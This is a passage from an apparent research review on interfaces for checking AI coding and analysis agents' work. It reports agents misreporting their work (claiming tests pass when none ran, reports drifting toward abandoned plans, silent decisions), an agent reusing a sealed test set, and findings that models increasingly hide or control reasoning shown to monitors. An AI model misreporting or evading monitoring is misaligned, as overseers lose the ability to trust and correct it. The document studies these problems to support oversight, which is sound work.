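Many reviewers start with the report, and some read nothing else. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much of the agent's work the report covers, using 5,851 sessions with 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from SWE-chat, the collection of real programming sessions behind the FeedbackTrace test, and 83% of them used one product, Claude Code. The study treated the agent's final message as its report. A language model split the reports into 20,641 claims. About 63% described an action, 32% an outcome such as "all tests pass", and 5% something the agent had not done.

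Software then matched each claim to at most one logged action, by file name or command where possible. A language model handled most of the rest. *Omission* is the share of the log that no claim refers to:

Om(L, R) = 1 − |{a ∈ L : match(c) = a for some c ∈ R}| / |L|

L is the set of logged actions, R is the set of claims in the report, and the vertical bars count the members of a set. Suppose one part of the overnight run has ten logged actions. The agent opens the data, counts the blank fields, deletes 212 records, fits the old predictor, fits the new one, scores both, edits the scoring rule, scores both again, draws a chart and saves it. The report makes three claims, one about the second scoring and two about drawing the chart. These claims cover two of the ten actions, so omission is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

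Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, average omission was 0.906, meaning that reports referred to 9.4% of the actions on average. Median omission was 0.949, so a typical report referred to about one action in twenty.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading, writing or running a command, without guessing at others. They scored the list with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances how much of the list is correct against how much of the log it covers. The average was 0.20, which is the basis for saying that a reader can recover about a fifth of the log. The scoring was generous in one way, because the model got credit for knowing that the agent had changed three files even if it didn't know which ones.

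Both results depend heavily on length. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Four claims can match at most four actions, so a report and session of these lengths can't have an omission below 0.93, however well the agent chose what to mention. Even a perfectly correct list of four actions would get an F1 of only 0.13. The measured medians, 0.949 and 0.143, are close to these limits. The study most firmly establishes that reports are very short compared with the work.

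It also found that reports tended to *drift toward the plan* as the agent's actions departed from it. The researchers could extract a stated plan from 2,646 sessions, and on average the agent abandoned 28% of the planned steps. For the 2,327 sessions that also had a usable report, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated how much of the report's sequence of action types appeared, in order, in the plan, and subtracted how much of it appeared in the log. A positive difference means that the report resembles the plan more than the log. The median was zero and 39% of sessions were above it, so reports in general were not closer to the plan. But the difference rose as the agent's actions departed further from the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55, and reports typically resembled the plan more than the log in the sessions where the actions departed furthest.

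Some of that rise is built into the measure. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so the number can't be positive. Each abandoned step loosens this limit. Repeating the calculation with reports from unrelated sessions would show how much drift remains beyond this effect. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say that the result shows neither intent nor inaccuracy about outcomes. It is still a reason to show the plan beside the log, because a report on the overnight run could describe the comparison the agent had planned and leave the pharmacologist unaware that the scoring rule had changed halfway.

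### Whether reports leave out what matters

A good summary should omit most actions. If the pharmacologist's agent reported only the 212 dropped records and the new scoring rule, its omission score over 400 steps would be 0.995. A report that listed 100 routine file reads would score better, at 0.75, but would be nearly useless. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that a report covering everything would be as long as the log, but their measure gives every action the same weight, so it can't show how many important actions are missing.

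Their closest evidence is that omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written. The difference is small, and later edits are a weak test of importance because developers also rewrite code for reasons of taste and can't correct problems they haven't noticed. The data might allow a better test. About 0.3% of the tool calls (1,148) matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as recursive deletions, and the share of those that reports leave out would be more useful to a reviewer than the overall figure.

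*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring important omissions. It uses 4,799 questions about the failures, decisions, risks and other facts in 37 coding tasks. A language model scored 52.0% when it read only the agents' accumulated reports and 92.7% when it had the full record. Two other models then judged which questions in a sample were relevant to a supervisor's decisions. On the 125 that both considered relevant, the gap was almost as wide (55.3% against 91.4%). The agents could have supplied the missing information, since copies of them answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked directly. In one task, the agent had found that a password change could crash a website for some users instead of logging them out, but its reports did not explain when this would happen.

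The report often mentioned the relevant event, but too vaguely to answer the question. Two human annotators attributed 55% and 59% of the gap to such cases. Adding a bare mention to reports made no detectable difference, whereas adding evidence raised scores by about 19 points. "1,688 patients remained after cleaning" is a bare mention of this kind. The readers and the judges of relevance were all language models, so the figures for human experts may differ, but the objection that reports leave out only trivia looks wrong.

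Better writing at the same length helps only a little. When Xu and colleagues had a model that could see the full record rewrite the reports, scores rose by about eight points. Closing much of the remaining gap probably requires longer reports, or summaries that link to the log.

### When the report claims too much

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had also hoped to measure how many claims were unsupported. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, the language model that placed claims in the log, judge whether the log supported them, and then judged 99 of the claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model judged 66 of the 99 claims supported, while the human coder judged only 36 supported. The two agreed on 55 claims, little better than chance (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.185). In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model judged the claim supported and the human coder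 did not.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

They therefore drew no conclusion from the model's figure of 35.3% unsupported claims. The omission result still holds, because a checker that is too lenient understates how much of the log reports omit. The failure is more serious for an interface, because if it put a green tick beside every claim this model accepted, more than half the ticks in the sample would be wrong. One claim that failed the hand check was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched the test files but never run them.

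Yang and colleagues got better results from the same collection of sessions. One researcher annotated 435 reports and another verified the annotations. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). Their detector combines the newer GPT-6 Astra with a guide to common kinds of misreporting, and its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports averaged 93%. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Stronger models and specific instructions both seem to help, but the two studies used different tasks. Before showing any checker's verdicts to reviewers, a designer should check a sample of them by hand, on the kind of run the checker will be used on.

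Some checks don't need a model. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) uses counts and fixed lists of phrases to compare an agent's final message with its command log. It flags runs in which the agent claims that tests pass without having run any, or executes a destructive command and never mentions it.

An agent's report seems more trustworthy when it admits failure than when it claims success. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which had claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer with little time should check claims of completion first.

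### How far to trust reasoning text

Reasoning text can reveal things that appear in neither the log nor the agent's report. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring reasoning text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. For example, if the agent wrote during the night that the old predictor was ahead and that another scoring rule might help, the pharmacologist would learn that it considered changing the rule because the old predictor was winning.

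The absence of such a sentence means much less. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), reasoning text is most useful for catching harms that require complex reasoning, which the model probably has to write down. Choosing a more flattering scoring rule takes little reasoning, so the model may not write it down. The text may also be missing or shortened. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the products had saved summaries.

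This record is also getting weaker. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are deteriorating. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes models that solve harder problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when told to. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes the first ability to better base models and some architecture changes, and finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase the second. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies, and neither ability shows that models routinely hide anything in ordinary work. But both organisations expect or observe a decline, so a review interface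 that depends on reasoning text may become less reliable with each new model.

### Which record should back which statement

A view should support each statement with the record closest to what the statement describes, and label anything the agent wrote as the agent's own account.

| Statement in the view | What should back it | In the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did this. | The log entry for the action | The command that removed 212 records |
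| The agent did not do this. | A search of the complete log, and file versions from before and after | The original patient file, identical in the evening and the morning |
| The result passed a check. | A logged check on the delivered version | The scoring script's output for the final table |
| This choice changed the result. | A rerun with only that choice changed | The gain with the 212 records restored |
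| The evidence justifies this choice. | The source, and the name of the person or model that judged it | The hospital's guide to its data fields |
| The agent made this choice for this reason. | The report or reasoning text, labelled as the agent's account | The agent's explanation of the new scoring rule |

If the right kind of record doesn't exist, the view should show "no check found" instead of relying on the report. If two records conflict, it should show both. For example, the agent may report that it used one scoring rule throughout while the log contains an edit to that rule, and the pharmacologist needs to see the two side by side.

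Any record can contain evidence against the result. If the agent wrote in its reasoning text that the old predictor wins under the first rule, that doesn't prove it does, but the claim should appear next to the 4.1 points until a rerun shows whether it is true.

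## Summarising in layers without losing evidence

The reviewer of a 400-step run has time to open only a few of its records, even when the right record supports every statement in a view, and sees the rest of the run only in summary. Most current tools therefore present a run in layers, with a short overview at the top, the complete log at the bottom, and one or more levels in between. Designers call moving from a summary to the records beneath it *drill-down*.

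### When a summary is good enough

A summary is *sufficient* for a verdict if no two runs that deserve different verdicts produce the same summary. If S(r) is the summary of a run r, and V(r) is the verdict that r deserves on the available evidence, then for any two runs:

S(r₁) = S(r₂) implies V(r₁) = V(r₂)

A single pair of runs can show that a summary fails. Suppose the summary of the overnight run is "Cleaned the data and compared the models". Now imagine a second run, in which the agent removed 12 duplicate rows, kept the scoring rule that the pharmacologist had chosen in the evening, and also found a gain of 4.1 points. The second run may deserve approval. The first doesn't yet, because the agent dropped 212 patients and changed the rule after seeing a result. But the sentence is true of both. One added line separates them:

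> Of the 1,900 patients, 212 were dropped for blank fields, and the scoring rule was changed after the first result. With the blanks filled in and the first rule restored, the old predictor leads by 0.6 points.

The reviewer needs the last number (invented, like the rest of the example) to judge how much the two choices matter. If the new predictor still led by 3.9 points after the same rerun, they would matter much less.

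Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the verdict the reviewer has to reach. "Cleaned the data and compared the models" might be enough for someone who only has to decide whether the agent attempted the task. A summary also needs to give the reviewer grounds for believing it. The single word "reject" would be sufficient if it appeared on exactly the right runs, but the reviewer would have no reason to trust it. Even when a summary is sufficient, people can miss an error that it plainly shows.

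Nobody can check every pair of runs, but a designer can test a summary by copying a finished run, changing one fact that should change the verdict, and generating the summary again. For example, if the scoring rule changed after the first score, the designer could move that change to before it. If the new summary means the same as the old one, the summary has failed the test.

### Why drill-down does not repair a bad summary

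Linking "cleaned the data" to the command that removed the 212 records helps only if the reviewer has a reason to click on the link. Rasmussen and Lind (1981), in *Coping with complexity*, studied how operators of industrial plants deal with thousands of instruments. They observed that skilled operators have firm expectations about the state of the plant and look for signs to confirm or disprove them only when in doubt. A pharmacologist expects an analyst to clean the data, so the phrase raises no doubt that would lead them to open the link.

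*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a tool for diagnosing failed runs by groups of agents, provides such cues by marking each action as completed, failed or not started. In a study with 12 developers, nine relied on these marks to decide which actions to examine. One participant also opened an action that the agents had misleadingly counted as progress, because the summary beside it looked much like that of an earlier, unsuccessful attempt. She discovered that the agents were judging their progress without considering everything they had already learned.

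These developers knew from the start that the final answers were wrong. The pharmacologist who sees "+4.1" has no such warning, so the top layer has to include the reasons for doubt.

### How summaries lose evidence

The simplest way for a summary to lose evidence is to leave something out. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn et al., 2026) describes a run in which an agent trained an image classifier and passed with a score of 0.74 on a sealed test set. The agent had scored the classifier on that set twice. Researchers normally keep such data for one final measurement, because a person or agent who sees the score and tries again can end up choosing whatever happens to suit the test. The summary "Passed, 0.74" is accurate but omits the second scoring, which a reviewer would most want to know about.

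A summary can also merge steps that look alike but mean different things. For example, shortening the overnight log to "Scored both predictors (2×)" combines the score under the first rule with the score under the second. Merging steps is safe only if the difference between them couldn't change the verdict, as is usually the case with ten attempts to open the same file.

Summaries also lose evidence when their status labels can't express doubt. The command that removed the 212 records ran without an error, so DiLLS would probably mark it "completed". None of DiLLS's three marks means "completed, on an assumption that nobody checked". *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a viewer for agents that repair programs, handles this slightly better by labelling each outcome PASS, FAIL or UNSCORED. The third label at least prevents a missing test from looking like a successful one.

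A summary can also easily lose the order of events. If an interface groups the overnight run by file, all edits to the scoring script appear in one place and all results in another. Each entry is correct, but the reviewer can no longer see that the agent changed the scoring rule after the first result. Step numbers or times beside the entries would preserve the order.

The remaining loss, reporting the intended state instead of the measured one, contributed to the worst accident at a commercial nuclear plant in the United States.

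### The valve lamp at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should, but then failed to close, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. A lamp in the control room showed that the control system had signalled the valve to close, but not whether the valve had closed. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the operators relied on the lamp, believed the valve was shut, and did not heed other indications. They then cut back the emergency cooling water, and much of the reactor core was severely damaged.

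The lamp failed the sufficiency test because it looked the same in two situations that called for opposite actions. The President's Commission found that the lamp was added after the same valve had stuck open a year before. Somebody had recognised that operators needed to know about the valve, but the new lamp still showed only the command sent to it.

The lamp was one of several causes, including poor training and inadequate emergency procedures. It was also not unusual. *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (Rasmussen, 1983) quotes one of the operators telling Congress that "hardly any of the measurements that we have are direct indications" of what is going on.

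Agents' logs can mislead in the same way, because they can record a command to write a file that was never created. Zhao and colleagues asked small language models to produce 15 files from a synthetic patient's records. One model tended to specify locations that its restricted environment didn't allow, so some of the files were never created. After a second model, acting as a manager, compared the task with the contents of the workspace and sent the agent back once, completion rose from 44% to 78%. The scoring program checked only whether the files existed, so these figures don't show whether their contents were right.

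In the overnight run, the AI system should therefore report "saved the cleaned table" only after checking that the table is on disk with its 1,688 rows, not just because it ran the save command.

### Two ideas about what goes on top

The best-known rule for layered displays comes from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". *The Eyes Have It* (Shneiderman, 1996) repeats the rule once for each project in which it had proved necessary. The paper also lists three more tasks: seeing how items relate to each other, keeping a history of one's actions, and extracting a subset for use elsewhere. Relating items is especially useful in review. A pharmacologist who selects the 212 dropped patients should be able to see every result that depends on dropping them.

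Shneiderman also suggests how many layers to build. An overview beside a detail view works for magnifications of about 3 to 30, and designers can add intermediate views for larger ones. Shneiderman had maps and documents in mind, but as a rough guide, reducing 400 steps to seven lines, a factor of about 57, needs one intermediate layer.

The rule is about how to move through information, and Shneiderman calls it only a starting point. A strip of 400 coloured squares, one for each step, would count as an overview, but the pharmacologist could zoom, filter and click on it without learning that anything was wrong.

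Jens Rasmussen, an engineer who studied control rooms, and his co-author Lind distinguish *aggregation*, which combines small parts into larger ones, from *abstraction*, which describes the system in different concepts. Moving up a level of abstraction removes detail but also adds information about what the parts are for. In a summary's top layer, "Cleaned the data" is aggregation, since it puts 35 commands into three words. "Removed 11% of the patients to whom the result should apply" is abstraction, since it adds a fact that no single command contains.

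*A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems* (Rasmussen and Lind, 1982) gives five levels. The last column of this table adapts them to the overnight run.

| Level | In a power plant | In the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Production and safety goals | A fair comparison for the patients who will get the drug |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy and information | 1,900 patients in, 1,688 out |
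| Generalised functions | Heat transfer, control loops | Cleaning, fitting, scoring |
| Physical functions | Electrical, mechanical and chemical processes | Individual commands and scripts |
| Physical form | The location, shape and material of parts | Files and their versions |

The second row is particularly useful. Patients can be lost during an analysis, and counting them before and after each stage would reveal the loss. Comparing inflow with outflow in a plant reveals a leak in the same way, even if nobody knows which valve is responsible.

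In Rasmussen's account, the higher levels of the hierarchy explain what the lower levels are for, and the causes of faults are found at the lower levels. For example, the comparison's purpose requires the agent to keep sick patients in the data, but one line of code removed them. A reviewer can start with the purpose, find the level at which the actual state differs from the intended one, and search below it for the cause. Each layer should therefore show both states, such as "expected 1,900 patients, found 1,688".

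The evidence for using the hierarchy in interface design is mixed. Ham and Yoon (2001), in *Abstraction Hierarchy Based Information Representation in Designing UI of DSS*, report experiments in which it helped to identify and organise the information that users needed. *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* argues that the hierarchy has methodological and conceptual problems. Both papers concern engineered systems, which have a designer who knows what each part is for, whereas someone has to work out the purpose of each part of an agent's run afterwards.

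Rasmussen and Lind also foresaw that when a computer prepares the layers, operators may have to evaluate its processing as well as the plant if the display doesn't match the way they think about the plant. A pharmacologist who has to check a summary against the log has the same problem.

### How current tools build the layers

A tool can group steps by phase, by task or by file. Grouping by phase follows the order of the work, so it suits a reviewer who wants to know how the agent reached its result. Grouping by task puts each request next to what the agent did about it, which makes an unmet request easier to notice. The graph that Sun and colleagues built for monitors does this for records of runs and keeps each entry's position in the original sequence. Grouping by file helps a reviewer find every step that touched the patient table, but it loses the order of the steps.

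The grouping can come from fixed rules, from people or from a language model. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) uses rules to sort a programming agent's commands into phases, such as finding a bug, changing the code or validating the change. The phase depends on context, so a command that runs the tests counts as finding the bug if it comes before an edit and as validation if it comes after. When an agent repeats a command, the viewer shows one node with a separate tab for each occurrence, and a node that belongs to two phases has two colours.

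Across 3,973 runs, the graphs condensed an average of 35,664 lines per run into about 35 nodes. Most of this reduction comes from putting the text of each step behind a node, at roughly 1,000 lines per node. Merging repeated actions shrank the graphs by only about 15%. The viewer loses no evidence, because every node links to the complete text, but it doesn't mark which lines matter.

Fixed rules produce the same groups every time, take little compute, and can't add events that never happened. A reviewer who knows the rules also knows what the groups mean. But somebody has to write the rules for each field. A set written for programming agents may have a category for test commands but none for excluding patients.

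People can label an agent's run by hand, but too slowly for a run that needs approval within hours. Users of TraceView label how pairs of an agent's thoughts, actions and results are related. For example, they might mark that the agent misinterpreted a test result, or that the result had no influence on what it did next. Sajadi and colleagues cite an earlier project in which researchers labelled 14,000 such pairs from 120 runs, and the first round alone took months.

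A language model can write a heading such as "Excluded patients with blank fields" without being given a rule about patients, and it can find problems that nobody anticipated. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, uses automated analysis to find unexpected behaviour in transcripts that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In tests of the older model GPT-4o on hacking tasks, Docent showed that the agent was calling software packages that its environment lacked. Adding the packages raised the share of solved tasks from 68.6% to 78%. A reader who saw only the original scores would have blamed the model for failures caused by its environment.

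However, the summary may be wrong. In DiLLS, the marks come partly from asking the agents to evaluate themselves, so a mistaken agent can produce a mistaken mark. A sensible approach is to use rules to count, order and group wherever possible, and a language model to write headings and suggest what matters. Every line the model writes should link to the steps it describes.

The amount an agent writes about a step is a poor guide to whether the step belongs in a summary. Jyu and colleagues often saw agents think briefly before complex commands and reason at length before something trivial.

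### What the user studies measured

AgentGUI shows the same run in four ways: a feed of events, a timeline of where the time went, the terminal commands with their output, and a technical record of each call to the model. Eight people each reviewed two runs, one in AgentGUI and one in the ordinary viewer for the same agent. For each run, they answered 14 or 15 questions about the agent's activity, its use of time, the files it produced, its commands, and debugging.

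With AgentGUI, average time per question fell from 145 seconds to 90, and accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. All eight people were faster with it on questions about how the agent spent its time. We can infer this from the reported p-value of 0.008, the lowest the test can give with eight participants. The improvement in accuracy is less certain because, as Zhao and colleagues note, it was affected by one score of 50% with the ordinary viewer.

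The AgentGUI study measured how well people find facts, not whether they find errors. Each question told participants what to look for, and the quiz also told them where in the interface to look. The runs contained real faults besides the sealed test that an agent scored twice. One agent had copied the answers to its practice questions into its final instructions, so it scored 100% on those questions and 42% on the test. The results don't show whether participants would have noticed this, which a study could test by asking them whether they would approve the run.

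The runs were also short. Three of the four took 19 to 23 minutes, about as long as 15 questions take at 90 seconds each.

The evaluation of Graphectory Viewer has a similar limit. Five people searched sets of 25 runs for features such as a command repeated at least 20 times. They got 2 of 25 answers right with a command-line viewer and 21 with the graphs. Everyone used the command-line viewer first, and Jyu and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks may favour visual search.

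DiLLS tested a task closer to review, giving 12 participants 20 minutes to find out why a run had failed. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with the layered summary and 2.25 with a chronological log. The layers helped most with bad plans and skipped actions, which are hard to see one step at a time. However, the study had no reference list of true failures, so some of the extra reports may have been wrong. Participants' confidence also rose from 3.42 to 4.50 on a five-point scale, which is good only if their accuracy rose too.

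Participants also agreed with each other more when using DiLLS. All three people who examined a case reported the same 58% of its failures, compared with 20% when using the log. They may have agreed because they were right, or because they followed the same marks to the same places. If the marks caused the agreement, all three would miss any unmarked failure.

### A three-layer view of the overnight run

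The front page of the overnight run could contain seven lines:

- The new predictor leads by 4.1 points, on 1,688 of 1,900 patients.
- The agent dropped 212 patients for blank fields and never opened the hospital's guide to those fields.
- The agent changed the scoring rule after the first score. With the blanks filled in and the first rule restored, the old predictor leads by 0.6 points.
- The agent tried six versions and reported one. In one of the others, the old predictor was ahead.
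- Results by dose are missing. Whether any patients took the second drug is unknown.
- The agent searched for the old predictor's published accuracy and found nothing.
- This page leaves out 389 of the 400 steps: 322 that changed nothing, 51 that changed a file, and 16 errors that the agent later fixed.

The reviewer can see from the last line how many steps are hidden and what kind they are. "389 steps hidden" alone would be less useful, because it would look the same if 300 of them had ended in errors.

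The middle layer divides the run into seven groups, in the order in which they happened.

| Group | Steps | Hidden from the front page | Carried up to the front page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the request and the data | 40 | 40 | The agent never opened the guide. |
| Searching for the old predictor's accuracy | 25 | 24 | The search found nothing. |
| Cleaning | 35 | 33 | 212 patients dropped |
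| First version and first score | 60 | 59 | The first score came before the new rule. |
| Changing the scoring rule | 5 | 4 | The rule changed. |
| Five more versions | 190 | 185 | The old predictor led in one version. |
| Final score, chart and report | 45 | 44 | A gain of 4.1 points, but no results by dose |

The rule change has its own row, although it took only five steps. A program that formed groups of equal size would have grouped it with the versions, where it would be easy to miss. Opening a group shows the steps that the front page cites, every step that changed a file, and every error. The seven groups show 78 steps in total, and the middle layer hides the other 322.

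The bottom layer lists all 400 steps in order, one line each. It collapses long outputs and shows their length.

Each layer has to show the unresolved exceptions from the layer below. A group should never look better than its worst unresolved exception, so the cleaning group can't have a green tick while nobody knows what a blank field means. Higher layers can leave out the details of an exception once the log contains a later check that settles it. One developer whom Sheng and colleagues interviewed pointed out that later actions can compensate for a failed one, so the front page only counts the 16 fixed errors. Showing every exception in full at every layer would be no safer. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

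Rules can detect many exceptions, such as a fall in the number of patients, an edit to the scoring script after a score, or a requested table that doesn't exist. Detecting others takes judgement, and the monitors that Sun and colleagues tested often missed decisions worth raising or raised too many. The front page should therefore show whether a rule or a model flagged each exception.

A designer can test the front page by looking for two runs that differ in an important way but produce the same page. Moving the new scoring rule to before the first score would change the third line, so the page separates those two runs. But if one of the 51 file changes had altered the drug doses in the patient table, the page would look exactly the same. The designer can fix this by adding a rule that puts any change to the original data on the front page, and then look for the next pair of runs that the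 page fails to separate. Researchers face the same difficulty when they prune a graph of a model's internal computation to a readable size.

### When many agents work at once

AgentGUI's main screen shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a small office. This makes it easy to see which agents are busy, but a separate page for each agent is a poor basis for a verdict. The developers Sheng and colleagues interviewed wanted actions grouped by purpose, whichever agent took them. If one agent cleans the patient data and another scores the predictors, the fault is in the first agent's work but the misleading number appears in the second's. A reviewer needs to see both in one group, called "comparison of the two predictors".

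There is also no longer a single order of events. Two agents may work for an hour on different copies of the data, and the reviewer needs to know which copy each one started with. The middle layer then has to show where one agent passed something to another and which version it passed. *Atlas* (2026) draws a single run as a tree of paths and keeps the overview readable by combining neighbouring paths that the agent ruled out into one tile. With many agents, such a tile could hide that several of them gave up for the same reason.

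If the pharmacologist used 60 agents, each with six exceptions, the front page would have 360 lines, many with the same source. If all 60 agents used the cleaned table, the missing 212 patients should appear once, with a note that they affect 60 results. But a summary can also leave out too much. If 59 agents succeeded and one worked on the wrong file, it would be a mistake to write only "60 agents finished", because that one agent may have produced the number on the front page.

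DiLLS covers only systems in which one agent, the orchestrator, plans the work and assigns it. The orchestrator's plan already provides the top layer of the summary. When agents negotiate directly with each other, there may be no single agent with the whole plan, in which case the software that records the run has to assemble it.

An orchestrator also usually works from other agents' reports, so its own report can be a summary of summaries. If each round of summarising has a 90% chance of keeping a given caveat, the chance that the caveat is still there is 73% after three rounds and 53% after six. Exceptions should therefore go straight from the log to the front page.

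## Showing the paths the AI took, postponed and ruled out

To judge the version the overnight agent reported, the pharmacologist needs to compare it with the other five and with any the agent considered but never ran. The log may contain all of these but make them hard to find.

A chronological list puts each step next to the one before it rather than next to its alternatives. The overnight agent's first and final scores are about 200 steps apart, and nothing in the log marks them as alternative answers to the same question. An option that the agent considered but never tried may appear in only one sentence of the reasoning text. The reader has to notice that sentence, remember it, and realise many steps later that the agent chose a different option.

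A *branch* is a direction that the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out at a point where it had alternatives. To judge one, a reviewer needs five pieces of information, shown here for the change of scoring rule:

| Part of the record | In the invented run |
|---|---|
| Options considered | Keep the first rule, switch to a new one, or report both |
| Choice | Switch to the new rule |
| Reason | The agent wrote that a few extreme patients dominate the first rule. |
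| Evidence available then | One score, with the new predictor 0.3 points behind |
| Can the path be reopened? | Yes. The data and scripts still exist, and a rerun takes minutes. |

By morning, the reviewer also knows everything that came later, so they can easily lose track of what evidence the agent had when it made a decision. Here, that evidence affects how convincing the agent's reason is. Extreme patients can be a legitimate reason to change a scoring rule, but this agent raised the problem only after its first result was disappointing.

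### Atlas: a tree of decisions

In *Atlas* (2026), Suh, Zhang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI describe a tool of the same name that draws branches as a tree. Before building it, they interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers, whose agents work for under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours at a time. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. Another caught a wrong if-statement that invalidated a whole experiment, but only because the result looked suspicious to an expert.

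Suh and colleagues sort a reviewer's questions into three levels: what the run was for (*goal*), what the agent chose and set aside (*decision*), and what it produced (*artifact*). Atlas links these levels, so a user can trace a finding back to the decision that shaped it and then to the research goal.

The goal is the root of the tree, and each node below it is one turn of the agent's work. Branches show which paths the agent pursued, which it deferred, and which it ruled out and why. Clicking a node opens a card with the agent's actions, the artifacts involved, and how the step was meant to serve the goal.

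Users can also arrange the same artifacts in six ways, and whatever they have selected stays selected when they switch:

| Arrangement | What it makes easier to see | A question it could answer in the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| List | What exists | Which files did the agent produce? |
| Timeline | Order | Which scores came before the new rule? |
| Clusters | Themes and gaps | Did the agent read much about the old predictor? |
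| Table | Comparison along two dimensions | What gain does each version show under each rule? |
| Plot with two axes | Trade-offs and outliers | Is one version far from the rest? |
| Graph | Links between artifacts | Which results depend on the cleaned data? |

### What the Atlas study measured

For the comparison, 14 researchers each submitted two questions from their own work, and an agent investigated each question in a separate run. Each researcher then spent about 20 minutes reviewing one run in Atlas and about 20 minutes reviewing the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat log and a file viewer. The 28 runs took an average of 84 minutes and produced or collected about 170 artifacts each, mostly papers. An average run had 16 turns, 22 deferred options and 6 ruled-out options.

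The median rating for decision transparency was 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 with the ordinary workspace. Median workload was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without, on a scale from 0 to 20, and 13 of the 14 people reported a lower workload with Atlas. They were more divided on staying oriented, where three preferred the ordinary workspace because Atlas's added structure gave them more places to get lost, although two of the three attributed this to still learning the tool.

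The ordinary log contained the same pursued, postponed and ruled-out paths, but participants often couldn't find them there. The tree's advantage therefore came from how it arranged the information. Eight people used the abandoned paths as a list of things to try next.

The study doesn't show that participants found more errors, because it had no objective measure of error finding. Suh and colleagues say that it does not establish better verification, and users' ratings can differ from their accuracy. One task asked participants to find a decision they would have made differently and to explain whether the agent's reasoning was sound, but there was no reference answer for scoring their responses. One of the three questions behind the transparency rating asked whether participants could tell which directions the agent had considered and not pursued, which is what the tree displays.

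The runs also weaken the comparison. Those reviewed in Atlas happened to be smaller, averaging 151 artifacts against 190 for the others. In 11 of the 14 runs, the tool had recorded no findings, so many participants may have had no clear conclusion to accept or reject.

The best sign that the tree can expose an error comes from a one-week trial with six of the participants. A chat summary had led one participant to think an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had never managed to retrieve the intended dataset.

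### Who writes the reasons

In Atlas, the agent writes the reasons shown on the tree. Its instructions, which Suh and colleagues print in full, divide the work into cycles of five phases, two of which require the agent to list two or three deferred options. A run of 16 turns has about three cycles, so this quota alone would produce 13 to 19 of the average 22 deferred options. The agent may have thought of some of them only to fill the quota. In one phase it must also state why its choice beats the runner-up, so it argues for the choice regardless of what led to it.

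An agent's reason for choosing a path can be sound and still mislead a reviewer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), Miao, Pritchard and Zou gave agents opposite beliefs about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and had them analyse the same survey. Two agents saw nearly the same slightly negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence for its belief. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries had probably distorted it, and planned a correction. A reviewer who read this standard statistical objection on a tree of the agent's paths would find nothing wrong with it, but the agent with the opposite belief didn't raise it.

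The tree also can't show choices that the agent never recognised as choices. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) looks for these in the code instead. It compared the scripts and write-ups from 204 AI analyses and 19 human analyses of one dataset. The AI write-ups revealed about 64% of the decisions in the code, and the human ones about 53%. Between 7% and 9% of decisions were *silent*, meaning the write-up never mentioned them. The write-ups presumably described many of the other unrevealed decisions too vaguely to identify.

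A tool should therefore build its branches from code and logged actions wherever it can. In the overnight run, the code would show that all six versions started from the same 1,688 patients, even if the agent never treated that as a decision.

### Multiverse analysis

Even a perfect tree covers only the paths that the agent thought of. In a *multiverse analysis*, the analyst lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every combination, and reports all the results. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, credit the method to Steegen and colleagues (2016) and Simonsohn and colleagues (2020).

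The method addresses a problem much older than AI agents. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a project in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The statisticians Gelman and Loken call the range of reasonable choices open to an analyst the "garden of forking paths".

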